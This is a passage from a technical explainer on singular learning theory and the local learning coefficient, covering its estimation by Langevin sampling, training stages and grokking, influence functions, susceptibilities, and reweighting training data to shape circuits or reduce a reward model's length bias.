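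The logarithm matters where valleys cross. If the target for x = 1 is 0 instead of 1, the loss is ½(ab)², and its minima are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. Around the origin, the low-loss parameters form a cross with a thick centre. The area of this cross shrinks like √ε · log(1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

The LLC depends on the data as well as the model. If income and postcode always agree in the training data, the bank's weights of (½, ½) have λ = 1/2, because the loss then depends only on the sum of the weights. If the features vary independently, λ = 1. The bank's engineers could therefore use the LLC to check whether the data had determined the weight on postcode. In this example they could also count the positive eigenvalues of the Hessian, since the loss is exactly quadratic.

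### A trade-off between loss and freedom

The LLC's main role in the theory is to predict which solutions a Bayesian learner gives the most weight. The learner starts with a *prior*, which assigns a weight to every possible setting of the parameters, instead of picking one setting. It then multiplies each weight by e^(−nL(θ)), where n is the number of training examples and L is the training loss. Dividing these weights by their total gives the *posterior*. The sum of the weights near a minimum θ*, before this division, determines how much of the posterior lies there. The negative logarithm of this sum is the region's *free energy*, and the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior.

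Watanabe showed that, for large n, the free energy is approximately

F ≈ n · L(θ*) + λ · log n.

The second term comes from the volume of parameters that keep a substantial weight. Their loss must be within about 1/n of the minimum. This volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.11 and an LLC of 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 20. With n examples, B's lower loss raises its log posterior probability relative to A's by 0.01n, and its higher LLC reduces it by 15 log n. These effects cancel at about 14,400 examples. The posterior favours A by about 25 to 1 at 14,000 examples and B by about 300 to 1 at 15,000. Adding data gradually can therefore cause a sudden switch to a solution that fits better but leaves the parameters less freedom. If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower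 LLC, by a margin that grows with n.

### Estimating the LLC with noisy steps

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameter settings near a checkpoint and see how much higher their loss is. The method is *stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics*, which is gradient descent with random noise added on purpose. It has four steps:

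1. Record the loss L(θ*) at the checkpoint θ*.
2. Starting from θ*, repeatedly replace θ with θ − (η/2)[nβ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √η · ξ. The gradient comes from a small batch, γ sets the strength of a pull back towards the checkpoint, and ξ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1.
3. Discard the early settings, which are still too close to the start, and average the loss over the rest.
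4. Subtract L(θ*) and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ · [average sampled loss − L(θ*)], with β = 1/log n.

With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000. If the checkpoint has a loss of 2.000 and the sampled settings average 2.001, the estimate is about 72.

If we ignore the pull, the sampler visits a setting with excess loss e in proportion to exp(−nβe). When the volume of settings with excess loss up to ε is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss of the visited settings is λ/(nβ), so scaling by nβ gives λ. This is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

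Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory, and report that the estimates were accurate. They also followed ResNet18, an image classifier, while it trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, although most of the training losses fell to zero. As with sharpness, this correlation does not show that the lower LLC caused the better accuracy.

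### Settings that can spoil the estimate

The pull γ is the hardest setting to choose. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), it should let the sampler explore the whole region around the minimum without reaching other minima nearby. But even a pull that keeps the sampler in the right region distorts the result. In a quadratic valley, a direction with curvature S contributes

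½ · S / (S + γ/(nβ))

to the estimate. The true contribution is ½ whenever S is positive. With γ = 100 and nβ = 636, a direction with curvature 10 contributes 0.49, but one with curvature 0.01 contributes only 0.03. The estimate therefore depends on steepness, although λ itself does not.

The checkpoint may not be at a minimum either. Suppose the loss is ½(u − 0.2)², the checkpoint is at u = 0, nβ is 100 and the pull is negligible. The loss at the checkpoint is 0.02, but the sampled settings drift towards the minimum and their loss averages 0.005. The estimate is then 100 × (0.005 − 0.02) = −1.5, although a true LLC cannot be negative. Researchers often apply the estimator throughout training, when this problem can arise. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull gave stable estimates at their partly trained checkpoints.

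The difficulties are more serious in a billion-parameter model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the sampler on the language model Pythia-1B, using the default settings of a public software library. They ran it on five components and on the full model, each at four of the 154 released checkpoints. After 160 steps of size 0.00001, the noise alone had moved each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, roughly three times the typical size of a weight. All 48 runs ended outside the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Almost all the estimates were negative, because the gradient steps had also fine-tuned the model on the test batch.

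A stronger pull did not solve the problem. Keeping the sampler inside the region required a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the gradient hardly affected the steps, so the samples reflected the pull rather than the loss surface.

One remedy is to replace the training loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, so that every checkpoint is at a minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes this change and estimates the volume from a few samples, whereas the Langevin method may need many passes through the data. Ji and colleagues also use the KL divergence.

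Anyone using the Langevin estimator should measure how much the sampled models' predictions differ from the original model's, and repeat the estimate with a different pull and step size. Estimates made with different settings aren't comparable. If the estimates for all the checkpoints of a run use the same settings, changes in the estimate over time can still be informative, though some may come from growing weights or changing steepness.

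### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide a language model's training into stages. The model had two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They smoothed its LLC curve and set a boundary between stages at each plateau, where the estimate briefly stopped changing. This gave five stages. They then checked whether the model's behaviour and attention heads had changed in each one.

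In the first stage, the model learned which tokens commonly follow one another. In the second, it began to use the positions of tokens and learned longer common phrases. The third and fourth stages produced an *induction circuit*, which continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If a story mentions "Petra Novak" and later "Petra" again, a previous-token head marks the earlier "Novak" as following "Petra", and an induction head uses this mark to predict "Novak". The previous-token heads formed in the third stage and the induction heads in the fourth.

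The induction circuit is a form of *in-context learning*, in which a model uses information in its input to improve its predictions without changing its parameters. The second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, needed in-context learning to succeed at its task. Each input contained example pairs (x, y) from a new linear rule, and the model had to predict y for the next x. It first learned the best prediction it could make without the examples, then learned to use them, and in its last two stages specialised in the kinds of rule common in training.

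Runs with other random seeds gave similar stages. For the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show the boundaries between stages as clearly. This is good evidence that the LLC detects changes in these small models, but weaker evidence about what it detects, because most but not all stages matched a recognisable change, and Hoogland and colleagues chose what to measure separately for each model. They call the results preliminary evidence of a link.

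One can locate a change inside the model by measuring the LLC while varying only one component's parameters. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues introduced this *refined* LLC in 2025, and Ji and colleagues report that it separated attention heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms were already known. The refined values for two components do not always sum to the value for both together. In the model abx, λ is 1/2 when only a varies, 1/2 when only b varies, and also 1/2 when both vary, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

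### Grokking as a move between solutions

Some networks fit their training data early, do badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly learn to generalise. Researchers call this *grokking*. A common example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network can memorise the sums in its training set, or it can learn a rule that also works for other sums. Both solutions have almost no training loss, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

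In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explain grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a higher LLC to a generalising basin with a lower one. When the two basins have equal loss, Watanabe's formula favours the one with the lower LLC. In the theory, a lower LLC also means a lower expected error on new data for a Bayesian learner.

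They studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, because these are simple enough for an exact formula. To add numbers from 0 to p − 1, a network needs 2p inputs and p outputs, so each hidden neuron has 3p weights. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 changes nothing, which leaves 3p − 1 independent directions. Under technical assumptions, a network with K neurons therefore has

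λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

up to a maximum at which extra neurons no longer add new functions. For p = 7 and K = 10, the network has 210 weights and λ is 100. If a solution uses only four distinct neurons, the same formula can give 40, under further assumptions. In this sense a solution that needs fewer neurons is simpler, even if the network has just as many weights.

In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, LLC estimates made from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation and varied with how severe the grokking was under different training settings. An engineer could therefore look for signs of generalisation without a test set. But the formula identifies only which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer. It does not predict when gradient descent will reach that solution, which Cullen and colleagues treat as a separate question and study only by experiment. Their exact results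 also cover only one small type of network.

### A test against a known circuit

If the data fix a component's parameters tightly, that component should matter to the model's predictions. Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B, using a circuit they had identified without measuring the loss surface. Each of the model's 16 layers has eight attention heads and one *MLP*, a block of ordinary neurons, for a total of 144 components.

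The task was to close brackets. After "( [ ] (", the next closing bracket must be ")". With four types of bracket, the final model's top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. This figure understates the model's skill, because it often predicted another opening bracket, which was usually allowed. When limited to the four closing brackets, the model was right 86% of the time.

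Ji and colleagues found the circuit by switching off components, restoring them and tracing what they passed to one another. The circuit has 26 components in five stages. The first stage identifies each bracket, and the second keeps a list of the brackets still open. The third reads off which type must close next, the fourth turns this into a closing bracket, and the fifth adjusts the final prediction. When the researchers removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

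They then measured the loss surface around each component at all 154 checkpoints. They moved only that component's parameters in random directions by about a tenth of their typical size and recorded the KL divergence from the unmodified predictions. For small movements, the average divergence is proportional to the trace of the component's Fisher information. To measure how much the component mattered, they set its output to zero and recorded the KL divergence again.

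At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, but that test had 177 positions, compared with 5,493 for the artificial strings, and nobody had checked that the same circuit handles natural text.

### What the correlation of 0.51 means

The main result is that a component's Fisher trace and the effect of removing that component tended to change together during training. For each component, Ji and colleagues computed how much both quantities changed from each checkpoint to the next. They ranked both lists of changes and used regression to remove whatever could be predicted from changes in the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation between what remained is the *partial rank correlation*. Its median across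 all 144 components was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of them.

So when a component's Fisher trace rises unusually fast, the effect of removing it tends to rise too. The result is similar for components inside and outside the circuit, with medians of 0.56 and 0.49. It is weaker when calculated on the values themselves instead of their changes, with a median of only 0.15.

To see whether the link was specific to each component, Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace with the median removal effect across the whole model, and with the removal effect of another component chosen at random. The table also includes two other measures, explained below.

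| Measure | Own removal effect | Median effect across the model | Another component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Each component's Fisher trace correlated with the model-wide median effect almost as strongly as with the component's own effect, so most of the 0.51 correlation reflects a trend that the components share. Part of it is component-specific, because 82% of the components had a trace that correlated more strongly with the component's own effect than it typically did with other components' effects.

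One would expect a shared trend, because a component's parameters affect the predictions only through the rest of the network. If later layers start to depend more on a head's output, the head's Fisher trace rises even if its own weights stay the same. Ji and colleagues confirmed this by building hybrid models from neighbouring checkpoints. They attributed 44% of the changes in Fisher trace mainly to the later layers, 35% to the earlier layers and only 21% to the component's own weights.

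The *gain Fisher* is the curvature in the direction that turns a component's whole output up or down. It tracked the effect of removing the component almost perfectly. This is less impressive than it looks, because setting an output to zero is a stronger version of turning it down slightly. The measure is still useful because it is specific to the component and doesn't require choosing a replacement for the missing output.

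### What the geometry adds beyond Fisher information

The LLC should differ from the Fisher trace because it counts constrained directions regardless of steepness and accounts for directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola.

Ji and colleagues computed the count from the eigenvalues of the Fisher information. A direction with curvature S adds ½ · S/(S + s₀), which is almost ½ if S is far above the threshold s₀ and almost nothing if S is far below it. At a threshold of one millionth, the count was much more specific to each component than the Fisher trace. But the correlation between a component's count and the effect of removing it was only 0.09 for components of the circuit, against 0.47 for the rest.

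A circuit component can become more important without constraining any new directions. If the curvature in one direction rises from 0.01 to 1, its contribution to the trace grows a hundredfold, while its contribution to the count stays just below ½. Ji and colleagues conclude that the components of the circuit grew in this way. A researcher who tracked only the count would miss much of this growth.

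The count also depends on the threshold. It roughly quadrupled each time the threshold fell by a factor of ten, with no sign of levelling off at a value that would estimate λ. The billion-parameter model has many directions with very small curvature and no clear gap between constrained and free ones. These experiments therefore measured how many directions exceed a chosen curvature, but did not find the LLC that the theory defines.

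Within the region where predictions stayed nearly the same, the loss's departures from a parabola typically changed the estimate by less than 0.1%. These departures did not identify the components that mattered, but they correlated with the Langevin sampler's estimates, at 0.50 after controlling for the Fisher trace. Ji and colleagues infer that a sampler that moves far from the checkpoint partly measures how steeply the loss rises farther out.

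Tests on pairs of components gave slightly better evidence for going beyond Fisher information. Suppose the output is a + b − ab and both a and b are 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. Each component is a backup for the other, so removing one at a time doesn't reveal their effect. Ji and colleagues measured how much changing one component altered the network's response to another, and compared this with the extra effect of removing both. After controlling for the Fisher information, the median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for pairs in the circuit, and about 0.05 for other pairs. The difference appeared in three fresh batches of strings, but it is small.

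The results also depend on how one measures distance between parameters. When Ji and colleagues used noise of the same absolute size for every weight instead of scaling it to the typical weight, the final correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.86, and the one for natural text rose from 0.16 to 0.56. This change also altered the size of the movements, so the cause of the increases is uncertain. These estimates depend on the choice of coordinates, although the true LLC would not. The evidence comes from one model and one artificial task.

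### Bayesian theory and gradient descent

The main objection to these explanations is that Watanabe's results describe Bayesian learning, while engineers train networks by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs all parameter values at once, so the volume of a basin affects the result, but gradient descent follows a single path. For example, training the model abx from (0.1, 0.1) always ends at (1, 1), however much low-loss volume there is elsewhere. Watanabe's formula also predicts switches as the number of examples grows, whereas stages and grokking appear as training continues, even on a fixed dataset.

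Hoogland and colleagues accept this and use the theory only as an analogy. It gave them a reason to look for plateaus in the LLC, and they tested the resulting stages by looking for changes in the model. The success of that test does not depend on whether training is Bayesian, but it also does not establish Watanabe's explanation of the changes. The simplest version of that explanation predicts that the loss falls and the LLC rises, but in their transformers the LLC fell during some stages. They note that smaller terms in the formula may also matter.

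Cullen and colleagues give a stronger reply, based on the noise that random batches add to ordinary training. Mandt and colleagues showed in 2017 that training with a constant learning rate can sometimes behave like sampling from a posterior. Noisy training spends more time in large low-loss regions, so their volume would matter after all. But Mandt and colleagues assumed a roughly quadratic loss around one minimum, and singular learning theory is most useful where that assumption fails.

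Even a perfect Bayesian sampler may take a very long time to reach the solution with the most posterior probability. The time needed to cross a loss barrier of height B grows roughly as e^(nβB). With nβ = 636, a barrier of 0.01 multiplies the time by about 600, and a barrier of 0.05 by more than ten trillion. So the generalising solution's higher posterior probability can't by itself explain how long grokking takes.

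Experiments give the connection some support. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study of small *autoencoders*, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. In that study, both Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent switched suddenly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated LLC jumped when they did. The ResNet18 results also fit, since noisier training led to lower estimates. But Cohen, Damian and colleagues showed that large learning rates push training towards lower sharpness even without random batches. Lower curvature reduces the LLC estimate when the pull is held fixed, so the lower estimates could come partly from the edge of stability and not from a Bayesian preference for volume. Separating the two would require changing the noise while holding the sharpness constant.

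## Tracing the shape of the loss back to training examples

Each training example has its own loss surface, and training descends the average of these surfaces. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and has to predict three numbers, 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(θ − y)² on each number y. Each number contributes a parabola with its lowest point at θ = y, and the average of the parabolas is lowest at the mean, θ = 3. Their slopes there are 2, 1 and −3. Training stops because the slopes add up to zero, although none of them is zero. One can use these slopes to estimate how the model would change without one of the examples.

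### The influence function

Suppose we reduce the weight of a training example z by a small amount ε. The training loss becomes L(θ) − εℓ(z, θ), where ℓ is the loss on one example, and its minimum moves by some distance δ. The slope of L was zero at the old minimum θ*, so at the new one it is about Hδ, where H is the Hessian. This has to cancel the slope of the part we took away, which gives

δ ≈ ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

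With n examples, removing z completely means setting ε to 1/n. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts slopes into distances, so a slope of 1 moves the minimum by 0.1 per unit of ε in a direction with curvature 10, and by 100 in a direction with curvature 0.01.

To find the effect on a test example, we multiply this movement by the slope of the test loss. The *influence function* is the rate at which the test loss changes as z gets more weight:

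I(z, z_test) = −∇ℓ(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Removing z therefore changes the test loss by about −I/n.

In the example, H is 1 and the slope for the number 6 is −3. The formula predicts that removing 6 moves θ by ⅓ × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 actually gives 1.5. The formula underestimates the change because it keeps the Hessian fixed, even though removing 6 also removes a third of the curvature. The error shrinks quickly with more data. If 1,000 numbers have a mean of 3 and we remove a 6, the formula predicts 2.997 and retraining gives 2.996997.

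Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. They estimate what would happen if researchers removed a training example and retrained the model. The estimates are good for models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, whose loss surface is a single bowl, but they are often wrong for neural networks.

### Three problems in deep networks

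One problem is that the loss may have many minima. Suppose the bank trains its loan model on two applicants with high incomes, one from a rich district and one from a poor district, and the target is 1 for both. Only the weights (1, 0) fit both applicants. If the bank removes the applicant from the poor district and retrains from (0, 0), the two features have equal values in the remaining data, so both weights grow equally and training ends at (½, ½). If it continues from (1, 0) instead, the weights don't change because they already fit the remaining applicant.

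The influence function also gives zero here, even though this applicant is the reason the model ignores postcodes. The model fits the applicant perfectly, so the loss on that applicant has no slope.

The Hessian may also have no inverse. On the curve of minima of the model abx, one of its eigenvalues is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The Hessian of a partly trained network can also have negative eigenvalues, and the formula then moves the parameters in the wrong direction.

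The third problem is unfinished training. Suppose training on 1, 2 and 6 stops at θ = 2, on its way up to 3. Removing 6 and training to the end gives θ = 1.5, a fall of 0.5. But removing 6 lowers the result of a finished run from 3 to 1.5, a fall of 1.5. The fall of 0.5 is smaller because it combines the effect of removing 6 with the effect of training for longer. The influence function at θ = 2 gives a fall of 1.33, which is closer to 1.5.

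### Damping and what it estimates

The usual fix when a Hessian has no inverse is *damping*, which adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1, a slope of 1 in a direction with curvature 10 gives a movement of 0.099 per unit of ε instead of 0.1. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the same slope gives 9.9 instead of 1,000. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. If λ is very large, the curvature hardly matters, and the formula ranks training examples by the dot product of their gradients with the test gradient.

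The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, so researchers keep only the first of its two terms, the *Gauss–Newton* matrix. For the usual classification loss, this matrix is the Fisher information.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the damped Gauss–Newton matrix for language models. This matrix is too large to store, so the paper approximates it with EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation that Merullo and colleagues used to study memorisation. EK-FAC uses the same directions in the weights as K-FAC but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the data. The calculation then splits a gradient into these directions, divides each part by its curvature plus λ, and adds the parts back together.

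These changes make the formula computable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out the new quantity. Let θˢ be the parameters where training stopped. The damped formula gives the first-order change in the minimum of

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on example i has moved from its output at θˢ. For squared error, it is half the squared change in the output. Minimising the whole expression reduces the weight of z while keeping the other predictions and the parameters close to where they were. When ε is zero, the minimum is at θˢ, even if training never finished. Bae and colleagues call the location of this minimum, as a function of ε, the *proximal Bregman response function*.

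Bae and colleagues then split the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts and measured each one on tasks that included image classification and language modelling. Most of the mismatch came from starting at the trained parameters, damping and unfinished training. The errors from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equations inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The influence function estimates did agree closely with the response function.

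*Steering by Influence* (2026) also points out that damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix, which began as numerical fixes, give exact influences for a different objective. These influences are useful for finding mislabelled examples, but they don't help a bank that plans to delete some applicants and retrain from scratch, because the response function misses the effect in the loan example for the same reason the original formula does.

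### Retraining and the run that happened

The order of the data also complicates attribution. According to Biderman and colleagues, data used later in training have more influence on a model. They also say that research on data attribution often confuses two questions: what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and retrained without an example, and what that example contributed to the run that produced the model.

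The answers can even have opposite signs. In the earlier run of the model wx, with a learning rate of 0.5, a step on the target 1 took w from 0 to 0.5, and then a step on the target 3 took it to 1.75. The table shows how the final w changes when we leave out one example.

| Training | Without the target 1 | Without the target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| This run, with 1 before 3 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Average over both orders | 0 | −1 |
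| Training until the loss is lowest | +1 | −1 |

In the actual run, the step on the target 1 helped raise w from zero, so leaving it out lowers the final w. If training continues to the minimum, however, leaving out the same example raises w from 2 to 3.

*Unrolled attribution* estimates the effect on the actual run by following it step by step. If z gets slightly more weight at step t, the parameters move by an extra −η∇ℓ(z, θₜ) per unit of weight. Each later step multiplies this extra movement by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss used in that step. The effect on the final parameters is therefore

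−η (I − ηH_T) ⋯ (I − ηHₜ₊₁) ∇ℓ(z, θₜ),

where T is the last step. In the table's first row, the step on the target 1 moved w by 0.5, and the next step halved that contribution to 0.25. The step on the target 3 moved w by 1.25, with no later step to reduce it.

The influence function is a special case. Suppose a run has settled near a minimum with curvature S and uses the example at every step. The effects of all the steps then add up to η + η(1 − ηS) + η(1 − ηS)² + …, which equals the inverse curvature 1/S. If training lasts only K steps, the sum in a very flat direction is about ηK instead of 1/S. Stopping early therefore limits movement in flat directions, much as damping does.

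Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom as an example of attribution for the actual training run. Following every step of that run requires the parameters at each step, or enough checkpoints and records of the data order to recompute them. Someone with only the final model can use influence functions but can't reconstruct the run.

### Covariances instead of an inverse

Another approach does not invert the Hessian at all. It draws parameter settings near the trained model with the Langevin sampler used to estimate the LLC, and records how different losses vary together across those settings. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test example. If training example m has weight ρₘ, the average of φ over the posterior changes with that weight at the rate

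−β Cov[φ, ℓₘ],

where β is the sampler's inverse temperature and Cov is the covariance over the sampled settings. Giving an example more weight makes settings with a high loss on that example less probable. If φ also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. Kreer and colleagues named this quantity the *Bayesian influence function* in 2025.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with β = 1, the sampled values of θ follow a bell curve with mean 3 and variance ⅓. The covariance of θ with the loss on 6 is −3 × ⅓ = −1, so the average of θ rises at a rate of 1 as 6 gets more weight. At that rate, reducing its weight from 1 to 0 would move the estimate from 3 to 2, as the influence function predicts. The calculation doesn't require inverting the Hessian because the samples already spread further in flatter directions.

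The two methods can differ where the loss is not quadratic. But the sampler's pull towards the trained parameters acts like damping, with λ = γ/(nβ) in a quadratic valley, where γ is the pull's strength. The samples also stay near the trained model, so this method would again give zero for the applicant who taught the bank's model to ignore postcodes.

The *loss kernel*, which Adam and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how similarly a model treats two examples by the covariance between their losses. In the example, the covariance is 0.72 for the numbers 1 and 2, because changes in θ that lower the loss on one usually lower it on the other. For 1 and 6, it is −1.94.

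### Susceptibilities and clusters of tokens

A *susceptibility* applies the same idea to part of a model. For a text x, a next token y and a component C such as an attention head, it is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(θ), ℓ_xy(θ) − L(θ)].

Here φ_C is the rise in the average loss when only the parameters of C move, ℓ_xy is the loss on the token and L is the average loss. The susceptibility is positive if changes to the component that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on this token by less than the average, or to lower it. Computing the susceptibility for every attention head gives each token a list of numbers that describes how the heads would respond if the token had more weight in the data.

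In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed these lists for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text, including computer code, legal documents and scientific papers. They then linked each token to the tokens with the most similar lists and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

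The search found 510 interpretable clusters. One contains words that start a sentence, such as "Finally" and "Thus". Another contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and a third contains the commas in lists of email addresses. The same token can be in different clusters depending on its use. Full stops inside numbers are separated from those that end statements, and asterisks for multiplication from those that mark emphasis.

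Gordon and colleagues attribute the clusters to shared patterns in the data. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, and the model has learned those reasons, the heads should respond similarly to both tokens. The clusters also stayed coherent in larger Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are not specific to the smallest one.

As a check, they compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Half of the clusters matched a feature. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so some clusters may lack a match because the two models learned different things. These results are correlations between tokens and responses. To test whether the tokens in a cluster caused a structure to form, one would have to change those tokens in the training data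 and retrain the model.

### Choosing data to grow or suppress a circuit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran retraining experiments of this kind. *Patterning* is their name for using susceptibilities in reverse, to choose changes in the data that should produce a wanted change in the model. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each measured property and a column for each training example. Up to a constant, a small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the properties by dμ = χ dh. For a wanted change dμ, the smallest suitable change in the data is

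dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse* of χ. Suppose there is one property, and its susceptibilities to two examples are 3 and 4. To raise the property by 1, the formula adds 0.12 to the first weight and 0.16 to the second, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

Wang and Murfet's first experiment used the small two-layer transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. They calculated susceptibilities for its 16 attention heads and took the second principal component, which separates the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads, and repeated phrases from other text. Tokens with strongly negative values on this component are mostly ones the model could predict from an earlier repetition. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models with each setting.

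With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed, and the heads' susceptibility to repeated phrases was about a tenth of normal. With a weight of 4, the circuit formed earlier and more strongly. These models often had three induction heads, while models with normal weights had one or sometimes two.

As a side effect, the reweighted models had a higher loss on the original data than the model with normal weights. Suppressing the repeated phrases also changed how the heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

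Retraining therefore confirms that these tokens help to form the circuit, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities are needed to find them. A simple program can detect repeated phrases, and the experiment didn't compare the results with those from weights chosen that way. In two side experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the data by hand, for example by shortening long runs of spaces, and this also changed the structure they expected it to change. Computing the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, while training the model took the equivalent of about 15 million, so the measurement used roughly 500 times as much compute as the training.

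### Two rules for the same brackets

A second experiment is a better test of whether susceptibilities add information, because the right change to the data is less obvious. Small transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could succeed in training by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts, and only the omitted sequences could show which rule it had learned.

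Wang and Murfet measured how each training sequence affected the LLC of models that had learned to check nesting and of models that had learned to count. When two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian theory favours the one with the lower LLC, so raising the LLC of one rule should make the other more common. They found two kinds of sequence whose effect on the LLC differed greatly between the rules, and replaced some ordinary incorrect sequences in the data with many more of each kind. They then trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the sequences left out of training. Scores on this test are close to 1 for a model that checks nesting and close to 0 for one that counts.

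| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More sequences that are nested except for two extra closing brackets | 0.004 |
| More sequences whose counts differ by two and that mostly have too many closing brackets so far | 0.497 |

With the first kind of added sequence, all 100 models learned to count. The measurements were useful because a developer might have guessed that nearly nested sequences would teach nesting. Both rules reject the added sequences, so the new data did not indicate which rule was right.

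The second dataset also had the intended effect on accuracy, but not for the predicted reason. The added sequences should have raised the LLC of the counting rule, but the LLC fell in all the models, most of all in those that checked nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for the linear formula. The formula also assumes that ordinary training prefers the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, which they describe as a hypothesis.

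### Correcting a reward model

The largest test so far is on a *reward model*, which scores a language model's answers during post-training. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. If the preferred answer scores r⁺ and the rejected one r⁻, the loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ turns the difference into a probability. In such data, people prefer the longer answer slightly more often, but reward models learn a much stronger bias toward length.

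Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove that preference from a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They measured how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the losses on RM-Bench, a test with three levels of difficulty. In Easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or has more formatting than the wrong one. In Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

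They set a target that raised the loss on Easy comparisons and lowered it on Normal and Hard ones. The formula gave each training pair a weight, and they trained a new reward model from the same starting point. About 5% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, which only approximates a negative weight. A second version used 15 losses instead of three, with separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question.

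The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model got right. RewardBench 2 is a separate test. The first three rows are averages over five seeds, and the last is a single run in which the weights depended only on the difference in length.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| From three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
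| From 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |
| From length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

With three losses, accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Most of the gain came from chat, where accuracy rose by 36 points, compared with only 0.3 for code. The weights based on length alone overcorrected, so the model did better on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones. This does not rule out a simpler method. Wang and colleagues matched the scale of the length weights to that of their own weights instead of looking for the best scale, and a milder penalty on length might have worked better.

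They also did not compare their weights with those from ordinary influence functions. The comparison matters because their sampler used a strong pull (γ = 50,000 and nβ = 300), equivalent to damping of about 167 in a quadratic valley. If most directions have much less curvature than this, a dot product of gradients might give similar weights with far less computation.

### Explaining a side effect and testing the explanation

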